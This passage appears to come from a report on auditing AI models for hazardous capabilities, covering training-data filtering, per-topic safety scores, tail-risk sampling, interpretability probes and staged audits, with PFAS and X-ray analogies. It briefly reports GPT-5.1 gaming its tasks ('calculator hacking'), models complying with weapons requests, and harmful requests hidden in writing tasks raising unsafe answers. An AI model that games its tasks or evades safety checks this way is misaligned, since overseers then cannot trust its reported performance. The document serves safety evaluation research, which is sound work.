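That gap matters because WMDP excludes material judged too sensitive to publish. The filter has no examples of that material, and the public questions would not reveal it if it remained in the training data. The filter may still remove much of it, because the list catches many documents on related subjects, which use similar vocabulary. But WMDP scores don't measure whether it does, so a document-level audit can miss the same material as the proxy used to build it.

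The measurement of the list's recall has a similar weakness. O'Brien and colleagues report that the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in their test, and infer that the filter probably removes the vast majority of such documents. Most of the test documents were papers from the WMDP collection or rewritten versions of them. The rest were web pages that Llama had labelled, drawn from pages the list had already flagged, so the test could not include any web page that the list missed. The 98% is good evidence about papers like the ones that supplied the terms, but weak evidence about a web page that explains the same thing in everyday words.

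An independent check would need hazardous documents from people who had not seen the list or the WMDP papers. They could add a known number of these documents to the collection before filtering and count how many the filter removed, much as Australia's National Measurement Institute added known amounts of PFAS to cardboard. If the real documents were too dangerous to handle, experts could write harmless stand-ins using the same vocabulary.

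### What clean data leaves open

Clean training data does not show that the whole system is safe, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt. An audit of the training data therefore provides little evidence about the safety of a model with a search tool. The audit also checks each document separately, so it can pass several that are hazardous only in combination.

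O'Brien has since warned that filtering alone is not enough for models with public weights. He worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution and expects aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

Filtering also seems to work better for some hazards than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant to harmful retraining than its unfiltered counterpart, and easier to manipulate with examples of harmful answers in a prompt. They suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. If they are right, an auditor who finds no harmful documents can infer something about what the model knows but little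 about how it will behave.

### What developers report

Of the examples here, Anthropic's is the most detailed account of filtering by a major developer. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of detecting documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents to test the detectors on, so they had a language model write some. The model answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful documents and ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce the harmless ones.

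The best detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet given a written description of prohibited content, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96. A much smaller model that Anthropic had trained for the purpose scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so Chen and colleagues used the small model for the first pass and tried Sonnet as a second step.

Sonnet had the higher F1 score of the two detectors, but adding it as the second step made the filter worse. Filtering then slightly raised the trained model's score on the hazardous questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones in their test. The F1 score, a proxy for how useful a detector would be in practice, ranked the two detectors in the wrong order.

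They therefore used the small model alone. With a cut-off of 0.939, the filter lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, and they found no significant drop on the harmless tests. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because the model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. That figure is correct, but it makes a drop of about three questions in a hundred sound large. The model had little hazardous knowledge to lose. WMDP was also both the source of the harmful test documents and the final measure, so the concern about shared blind spots applies here too.

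OpenAI has revealed less. Its documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), describes filtering harmful content from the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that large developers have the resources for this work but keep the details to themselves, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright risks. O'Brien and colleagues had looked at statements from several developers and found none that explained precisely what the developer had filtered, how much, by what method, and how it had checked the result. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a developer audited its data carefully or only checked it against a short list of forbidden words.

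Some dual-use knowledge may be impossible to filter out. In describing GRAM, a later experimental method for controlling access to such knowledge, Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering by document is crude. If a long history of medicine contains one hazardous paragraph, the filter has to either keep the paragraph or discard the whole history. Models can also learn from short passages. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from occasional scraps of French in its English training documents.

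Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any. They wanted a model to learn as little medicine as possible while still learning biology.

The researchers tried two methods of filtering medical tokens. In the first, the model reads the medical tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it. The second method removes more information but leaves gaps in the sentences.

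Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by varying the cut-offs so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then training models with 521 million parameters on the rest. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology ability. When they replaced the medical tokens in the training data of their largest models, the models predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Document filtering had a much smaller effect, equivalent to using about 1/30 of the compute. Both kinds of filtering reduced scores on two sets of medical exam questions to around chance.

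Rathi and Radford's token filter worked better than their document filter, even though the token classifier had a lower F1 score (0.89 versus 0.94). The scores aren't strictly comparable because they measure different things, but this is another case in which classification scores poorly predicted a filter's effect on the model.

Accuracy still matters. When Rathi and Radford deliberately switched some of the token labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A lower cut-off can make up for a poor classifier by removing nearly all the medical text, along with a good deal of harmless text. A large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains, but it performs somewhat worse in all areas.

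Token filtering still requires deciding what counts as hazardous. The classifier flags tokens about medicine, but the developer wants to remove tokens that make a model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford point out that a few highly influential tokens might pass the filter because their connection to the subject is hard to see.

The percentage of a collection that a filter removes may also be the wrong thing to report. If a handful of documents is enough to teach a model a dangerous step, a filter that catches 99.9% of 100,000 hazardous documents still leaves 100, and an auditor needs to know what those 100 contain. Rathi and Radford suggest that very capable models might learn from the few examples a filter misses. They did not observe this. In their experiments, filtering became more effective as the models grew, but their largest model was tiny by 2026 standards.

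## Finding the hazards that an average score hides

Filtering training data misses some hazardous documents, and users can supply others in a prompt, so developers still have to test the finished model. If an average score is too coarse, testers can score each topic separately, read large numbers of individual outputs, or examine the model's internal activity.

### One topic in twenty

Suppose a four-choice test has 400 questions, 20 on each of 20 topics. A model answers every question on one dangerous topic correctly and guesses on the other 19. That topic is 5% of the test, so the model's expected score is

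0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 25% = 28.75%.

A model that guesses on every question scores 25% on average, and between about 21% and 29% in 95% of tests. An evaluator who sees only the average score across topics can't reliably distinguish it from a model that knows all 20 answers on one topic and guesses on the rest. The individual topic scores do distinguish them, because the chance of guessing all 20 answers on one topic correctly is about one in a trillion.

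Scoring by topic is free if the questions already have topic labels, but each topic score is then based on only 20 questions. Chance can move it by about 19 percentage points, compared with 4 for the overall score. To make every topic score as precise as the overall score, the developer would need 8,000 questions, which would cost about $440,000 at roughly $55 each, the cost of a WMDP question.

A topic score can hide a narrower subject in the same way.

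### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

Medical researchers have studied this problem in programs that read X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term "hidden stratification" for cases where a category contains an unlabelled subgroup on which a model does much worse.

Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They examined a model trained on a public collection of chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. He then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain.

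| Collapsed lungs in the test set | Share of cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 |

AUC is the chance that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The overall AUC mostly reflects patients whom doctors were already treating, but the model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later found that models gave X-rays higher scores for a collapsed lung when a drain was visible, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

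Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried listing subgroups in advance. A model for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of all the fractures and about a third of those the model missed. This method covers only the subgroups an expert thinks of, and new treatments can make the list out of date.

Their other method was clustering, in which a program groups images that produce similar activity inside the model. It split the collapsed-lung images into a high-error group, in which 17% had drains, and a low-error group, in which 84% did. But on a collection of bone X-rays, clustering barely separated the subgroups that the researchers already knew about. Standard audits by recorded attributes, such as age and sex, can't replace these searches. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral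 Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that such audits can't detect image features that nobody recorded.

An average can also hide failure on a labeled category. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested whether models that answer questions about images could find seven conditions in chest X-rays, using 432 images with each condition and 432 without it.

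| Model | Accuracy over all seven conditions | Collapsed lungs detected |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 69.8% | 38% |
| Lingshu-7B | 62.0% | 67% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8% | 0% |

The two models that detected no collapsed lungs still wrote fluent explanations of why the lungs looked normal. They also missed all 432 cases in a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung by hand. But their overall accuracy was barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so the problem was already partly visible in the average. MedGemma's average was more misleading. The model had the highest overall accuracy, but it missed most of the collapsed lungs and detected far fewer than Lingshu.

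### Safety scores by category

Some safety tests for language models now report results by category as well as an average. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) covers 335 kinds of risk, grouped into broader categories. A refusal scores 1, a partial answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. The table gives results for four of the 14 models.

| Model | Overall | Weapons | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
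| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

The last three models are almost identical on average, but DeepSeek V3.2 complied with far more of the weapons requests. The lowest category score doesn't reveal this, because all three models scored zero somewhere. It also doesn't show how serious the failure was. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst on automated decision-making, which is a real concern but much less serious than weapons. A regulator worried about catastrophe should choose the most serious categories beforehand and look at the lowest score among those.

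GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 in every category, but only because their companies' moderation software blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The scores are therefore evidence about the software, not about what the models would do without it, for example if someone stole the weights.

Broad categories can hide differences too. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) picked three models that answered between 18.6% and 20.9% of the test prompts unsafely. In the category for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, the rates ranged from 13.7% to 18.8%. In its radiological and nuclear subcategory, they ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%.

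### What a clean run of outputs can show

A category score still comes from a limited number of answers, and a dangerous answer may be too rare to appear among them. If a model fails in a share p of uses, and the uses are independent, the chance that n trials include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, evaluators usually set this chance to 5%:

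(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This rule of three is why the earlier calculations for AI models and food packaging gave about 300 cases.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
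| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero. But 300 clean trials can't exclude 10,000 failures in a million uses, so they are weak evidence of safety for a model that answers millions of questions a day. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use, so the bound doesn't apply to questions about topics that the tests left out.

Most evaluations ask each question once or a few times, although a model can give a different answer each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. They first generated one answer to each request by always choosing the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 more. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

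| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figure for the fifth model, Llama 3.2 1B, rose from 16.6% to 99.5%. These increases may be partly false alarms, because another AI model judged the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the tested model never gave a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Anyone who samples on this scale should have people check the answers the judge flags.

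Sampling 10,000 answers to every request also takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. This lets them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

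The probability of a harmful answer to one request is a poor guide to the probability for other requests with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to trick the models under test. One rewording of a request about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Estimating the risk in deployment therefore requires large samples of both requests and answers.

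### Forecasting rare outputs

Developers can't test billions of requests before release, but they may be able to extrapolate from a smaller number. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the dangerous behaviour. A request with a probability of one in 1,000 usually won't produce the behaviour in a single test, but it is more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion.

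In a larger sample, the most dangerous request is likely to be worse than the most dangerous one in a small sample. Jones and colleagues found that this increase follows a regular pattern. They transform each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such requests are. The points often lie close to a straight line, as a branch of statistics called extreme value theory predicts under certain conditions. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of requests.

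For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the most dangerous 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 0.1%. Those probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the most dangerous of 10,000 requests should have a probability of about 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 2%.

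Jones and colleagues applied the method to requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the average error for the single most dangerous request was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. Only 34% of these forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts matter because they may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

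With an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten, a developer can tell whether to expect a failure every day or every decade, but can't enforce a precise limit. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as users' requests, and that users don't adapt their requests to the model's answers, as determined attackers will. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to a thousandfold. They expect the method to work for larger deployments, but checking this would take millions or billions of requests.

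The forecasts also usually relied on a proxy. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, although the same information could be worded in many ways. Their forecasts were also reasonably accurate in a smaller check that used repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the risk in the other 70%, with good results, but this is a much easier test than using 900 requests to predict the risk in 90,000.

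*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. Predictable failures would help evaluators, though they would not necessarily be rarer or less harmful.

### Looking inside the model

All of these tests depend on a model's answers. A model may hold knowledge that its answers do not reveal, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because a model represents more concepts than a layer has numbers, and each number helps represent many concepts.

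A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few simpler patterns, called features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Here x is the list of activations, each d is the fixed pattern for one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Training favours accurate reconstruction and discourages using many features at once, so most of the f values are zero. One autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has about 16,000 features, with about 59 active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. An auditor could then look for features that correspond to a hazard.

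There is some evidence that this can work. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) searched an existing collection of feature labels for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and kept the top 20 results for each. These features matched the subjects of the WMDP texts, although the search had not used those texts. However, the search identified subjects more clearly than hazards, since the security features included ones for encryption and digital security, which are mostly defensive.

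Comparing hazardous and harmless texts on the same subject makes the selection of features more specific. *Don't Forget It!* (2025) describes an earlier method that chose features that were often active on hazardous biology papers but rarely on harmless ones, then set those features to a negative value whenever they became active. It performed worse than RMU, the unlearning method that WMDP's makers developed. The paper reports that an altered version preserves harmless knowledge better than either method. These results suggest that some features affect how a model uses hazardous biology, but not that researchers have found all the relevant ones.

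More recent work gives reasons to doubt that autoencoders find the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) created artificial data from known features and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The share of variation reproduced is also an aggregate proxy, and here it hid that these autoencoders had missed most of the features.

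Korznikov and colleagues then compared normally trained autoencoders for real models with versions in which they fixed part of the system at random values.

| Test | Trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| How easy the features are to interpret | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing behaviour by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

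These scores are so similar that a convincing label or a successful edit is weak evidence that a feature matches something real in the model. Two autoencoders can also behave alike without containing the same features, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). An auditor might therefore find a hazard feature with one autoencoder and not with another.

A simpler internal test can work well when the auditor knows what to look for. Kale and Bajwa trained linear probes on the internal activity of the models that had reported no collapsed lungs. The probes could partly distinguish the X-rays that showed one, so the models held information that never reached their answers. But training a probe requires labelled examples, so this method can't search for an unknown hazard. For now, finding a hazardous feature is a good reason to investigate a model further, but a search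 that finds none is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### What separate tests miss

A component-level audit can find only the hazards that someone has thought to list. The 2024 version of AIR-BENCH was meant to cover nearly all the risks named in government and company policies, and it listed 314. A new version two years later added 21 more, including the theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks. A model could have passed every test in the 2024 version without anyone checking it for those dangers. *Beyond Binary Labels* drew its 84 categories from policies in several countries, but Li, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may still miss rare, new or very local harms.

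Longer lists of tests also produce more false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 335 tests at the same rate, a harmless model would fail about 17 on average.

Testers can demand stronger evidence from each test, but they will then miss more hazards. In the 20-topic example, suppose they flag any topic on which a model gets at least a certain number of the 20 questions right.

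| Correct answers needed for a flag | Chance of flagging a model that only guesses | Chance of flagging a topic on which the model gets half right |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 20 | 57% | 75% |
| 12 of 20 | 2% | 25% |

The stricter rule almost eliminates false alarms but misses three quarters of the topics on which a model has substantial partial knowledge. More questions per topic would reduce both kinds of error, at the cost calculated above.

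Real comparisons have the same difficulty. *Beyond Binary Labels* reports its largest subcategory gap, between 11.6% and 26.0%, on radiological and nuclear prompts. If that subcategory has the average of about 100 prompts, two equally safe models would show such a gap by chance in about 1% of comparisons. But three models and 34 subcategories allow 102 comparisons, so one such gap would not be surprising. The true probability may be lower because the models answered the same prompts, but the gap still needs a repeat test.

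Models can differ greatly in safety even when a strict correction for multiple comparisons leaves no significant difference between them. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) compared models across ten areas of safety. The best model averaged 86.2% safe responses and the worst 52.4%. After correcting for all the comparisons between models, the researchers found no significant difference between any two, because each model's scores varied so much from one area to another.

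Parts that pass separate tests can also be dangerous together. *HazardAuditor* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI agent can take a series of steps that each look plausible but together advance a harmful goal. The same command may be harmless or dangerous depending on what the agent did before and whether anyone authorised it, so testing each command separately leaves out information needed to judge it.

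Testing every combination of risks quickly becomes impractical, since a list of 335 contains about 56,000 pairs and 6.2 million groups of three. Even combining a harmful request with an ordinary task can make unsafe answers much more common. *Beyond Binary Labels* embedded harmful requests in harmless-looking writing tasks, and the rate of unsafe answers rose by a factor of 1.9 to 8.4, depending on the model. Eight of the 11 models then gave unsafe answers more than 40% of the time.

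### When a broad test works better

Topic scores are good at detecting a lot of knowledge of one topic, but an average score works better when the hazard is spread thinly over many. Suppose a model scores 31% on each of the 20 topics, where guessing would give about 25%. With 20 questions per topic, it would probably not reach 12 correct answers on any of them, so the stricter rule would pass it. Over all 400 questions, however, 31% is higher than luck would usually produce.

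Broad tests can also detect a hazard that nobody has listed, as long as it affects the measurement. A total fluorine test responds to a new PFAS even if chemists have no reference standard for it. Similarly, a test of whether an agent can complete a whole cyberattack covers combinations of skills that separate tests of each skill would miss, even if the evaluators don't know in advance which combination will work.

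OpenAI has tried a broad search of this kind on ordinary conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past conversations from users who had allowed the company to use their data, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then ran an automated audit to find any new kind of misbehaviour. In a retrospective test, the audit found "calculator hacking", a new way GPT-5.1 gamed its tasks. Williams and colleagues conclude that the audit would have revealed the problem before release.

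Williams and colleagues also used the simulated replies to predict how often known problems would occur. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, however, the predicted rate of calculator hacking was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, while the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. Assuming that each problem would be as common as in the previous model worked about as well overall, but the simulation usually did better where the rate changed substantially.

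For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold at about 3 cases in 100,000, the limit given by the rule of three when 100,000 conversations contain no cases. Their search could easily miss anything rarer. They also used ordinary conversations, in which few people would be trying to build a weapon. A simulation like this can reveal an unexpected fault that many users would encounter, but it is unlikely to show what one determined attacker could get from the model.

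## Screening first and identifying second

Testers often screen items with a broad test, which takes little effort and can respond to hazards that nobody has listed. They then audit only the flagged items, using separate, more laborious tests that can show which hazard is present. This saves a great deal of work, but testers never audit the hazardous items that the broad test misses.

### Stepwise testing for PFAS

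Vestergren and colleagues designed a three-step workflow for the broad PFAS restriction proposed by five European countries, which has the same three numerical limits as the later rule for food packaging. A laboratory first measures total fluorine. If the reading is above 50 ppm, the company asks its suppliers which PFAS they used. If the suppliers give no reliable answer, the laboratory looks for carbon atoms with two or three fluorine atoms attached, which are typical of PFAS. One method is pyrolysis, which heats the sample without oxygen to break its molecules into recognisable fragments. In the third step, the laboratory measures named PFAS, usually after converting larger molecules into substances on its list.

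Vestergren and colleagues recommend a minimum list of 25 substances, out of more than 10,000 PFAS. They say the workflow finds products that break the rules but cannot verify that a product complies. They also warn that companies may sometimes add small PFAS on purpose at levels close to or below the fluorine limit.

A draft EU method partly closes that gap. The European Commission's *Implementation of Article 5 on the PFAS Restrictions in Food Contact Packaging* (2026), a set of slides for a meeting on 20 May, gives an example in which samples with 10 to 50 ppm of total fluorine go on to targeted analysis. The guidance the Commission published in June is more lenient.

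| Total fluorine | Draft method, May 2026 | Commission guidance, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 ppm | No instruction | "Could be considered compliant" |
| 10 to 50 ppm | Measure named PFAS | "Could be considered compliant" |
| Above 50 ppm | Check for PFAS; any found means the sample fails | Check whether the fluorine is organic; below 50 ppm of organic fluorine, the sample could pass |

The lower trigger would still miss high levels of PFOA. PFOA alone would have to reach about 14.5 ppm, or 580 times the limit for a single PFAS, to produce a fluorine reading of 10 ppm. The trigger would also send most paper to the laboratory for further testing. In the survey of paper and pulp described earlier, only pulp from new fibre ever had readings below 10 ppm. Screening saves little work when it flags nearly everything, just as pooling blood tests saves little when most pools contain an infection.

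The draft would also have inspectors choose packaging according to risk, check the manufacturer's documents, and chemically test a sample only if something looked suspicious. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but inspectors who never test packaging whose documents look fine can't learn how often those documents are wrong.

Wack and colleagues propose a way to choose packaging by risk. They score each material from 1 to 4 for how likely it is to involve PFAS, and give packaging made of several materials the highest score among them. Using the highest score instead of an average means that a risky coating counts in full however much plain board surrounds it.

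### Whether a reading below 50 ppm ends testing

Companies have received contradictory advice on whether a low total fluorine result is enough. The software company Sunhat states in a guide that packaging below 50 ppm of total fluorine is compliant "without further testing". The trade publication SPNews recommends targeted analysis even when a laboratory finds no fluorine.

The European Union's packaging regulation supports the second view. It sets three separate limits, and the manufacturer's technical documents must demonstrate compliance with all of them. The only effect of a total fluorine reading is that, above 50 ppm, suppliers must prove on request how much of the fluorine comes from PFAS. Packaging below 50 ppm must still meet the two limits for named substances, so a wrapper with 5 ppm of total fluorine and 30 ppb of PFOA is illegal.

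Sunhat's advice resembles the European Commission's guidance, which lets an inspector stop at a low reading. But the guidance cannot amend the regulation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The guidance also leaves food inspectors free to run their own checks under separate legislation. A low reading may therefore end one inspection, but it would not protect a company if another laboratory found 30 ppb of PFOA.

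These limits also apply in Northern Ireland. DAERA's *Packaging and Packaging Waste Regulation (PPWR) Regulation (EU) 2025/40 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the region's environment department, repeats the Commission's steps but does not endorse risk-based testing as an alternative to demonstrating compliance.

The uncertainty will probably last. Packaging Europe (2026) reports that on 20 May the Commission called its existing guidance outdated, but that the official version of 5 June changed only a few footnotes. The law firm Jones Day's *EU Publishes New FAQs on the PPWR* (2026) adds that the Commission's revised FAQs, issued just before the limits took effect, still contained no harmonised method for checking compliance. Until there is one, a careful company could follow the draft for readings between 10 and 50 ppm and run targeted analysis on a sample of the packaging that reads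 below 10 ppm.

### A staged audit for AI

An AI audit can also screen first and identify second. Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter, then capability tests to help determine the safeguards. An audit can add an automated step between these two that takes few resources to run.

| Stage | What testers measure | What the result can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute or general ability | Further tests and temporary precautions |
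| Automated tests | Scores on each hazardous topic and short simulated tasks | Expert testing of the topics that stand out |
| Expert testing | Named hazards and complete tasks, with safeguards removed | A decision on safeguards or release |

Like pyrolysis, the automated stage checks whether an alarm has a harmless explanation. A high score on hazardous biology might come from dangerous knowledge, from general ability, or from answer options that give away the answer. Testers can compare the score with the model's results on harmless biology and repeat the questions without the options. If the score is still unusually high, experts can begin their review there.

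Each added stage reduces false alarms but creates another chance to miss a hazard. If every stage catches 90% of the hazardous models that reach it, the three together catch 0.9³, or 73%. The early stages therefore need cut-offs that flag borderline models, since later stages can correct their false alarms but not their misses.

The process should also have more than one entry point, because a small model trained on hazardous documents might never reach the compute trigger. A regulator could also send models to the automated stage because of their training data or a credible warning from a user, or select them at random.

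### What outside auditors would examine

Developers currently control most of the later stages themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors check developers' safety and security claims, with access to information that the public can't see. Auditors would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the AI system
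- theft of models or user data
- social effects, such as addiction to AI

Brundage and colleagues argue that testing one model in isolation can give a misleading picture of risk. They would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, how it makes safety decisions, and the models it uses only internally. For example, a model might pass every test of its safeguards at a company whose weak security would let a thief take the weights and remove those safeguards.

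Auditors need much more access than an ordinary user has. Depending on the audit, they might need to see the model's internal activity, how the company trained the model and allocates computing power, and records of the company's safety decisions. They would also interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

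Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2 adds more confidential information and a review of the whole company, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

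If a company has a strong reason to hide a dangerous result, a clean level 1 audit does not rule out that it did so. Level 1 audits are more useful for finding problems than for showing that there are none.

The proposal also covers only "frontier" systems, which Brundage and colleagues define as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. This keeps the work manageable, but someone else would have to monitor older and smaller models.

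### A thousand systems

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 AI systems to check, 20 of them hazardous. A cheap screen flags 90% of the hazardous systems and passes 80% of the harmless ones.

| | Sent to full audit | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| **Harmless** | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| **Total** | 214 | 786 | 1,000 |

The regulator audits 214 systems instead of 1,000. Only 8.4% of those 214 are hazardous, but that is about four times the rate among all 1,000. Among the systems that the screen cleared, the rate is about 0.25%.

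The regulator doesn't know that the screen missed two hazardous systems, and might check for misses by auditing a random tenth of the cleared systems. Those 79 audits would find 0.2 hazardous systems on average. The table shows how little the regulator would learn from this check about the quality of the screen.

| Hazardous systems the screen catches | Hazardous systems cleared | Average number found by the spot check | Chance that it finds none |
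|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 0.2 | 81% |
| 70% | 6 | 0.6 | 53% |
| 50% | 10 | 1.0 | 35% |

Finding no missed hazards in a spot check is the most likely result for a good screen, but it also happens about a third of the time with a screen that misses half the hazards. Finding one is also ambiguous, because a good screen would produce that result 18% of the time. Finding two or more would be strong evidence of a weak screen, but the screen that misses half the hazards would produce that result only 26% of the time, so spot checks alone rarely expose a weak screen.

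Planting known hazards works much better. If the regulator slips into the queue 20 systems that have a known dangerous skill or a safe stand-in for one, a screen that catches 90% of them will flag at least 15 about 99% of the time, while a screen that catches half will do so only 2% of the time. However, planted hazards may be easier to detect than real ones, because the people who plant them can only imitate hazards they know about.

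The regulator can also target the spot checks. If the screen gives scores, systems just below the cut-off are more likely to be hazardous than those far below it, so auditing the highest-scoring tenth of the cleared systems would probably find more hazardous ones than auditing a random tenth. It would still be wise to choose some at random, because a hazard that the screen doesn't respond to at all could be in a system with any score.

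### Where to put the cut-off

The rule for safeguards also applies to audits. If a false alarm causes a loss of A and a miss causes a loss of M, the regulator should audit any system whose probability of being hazardous, given its screening result, is above A/(A + M).

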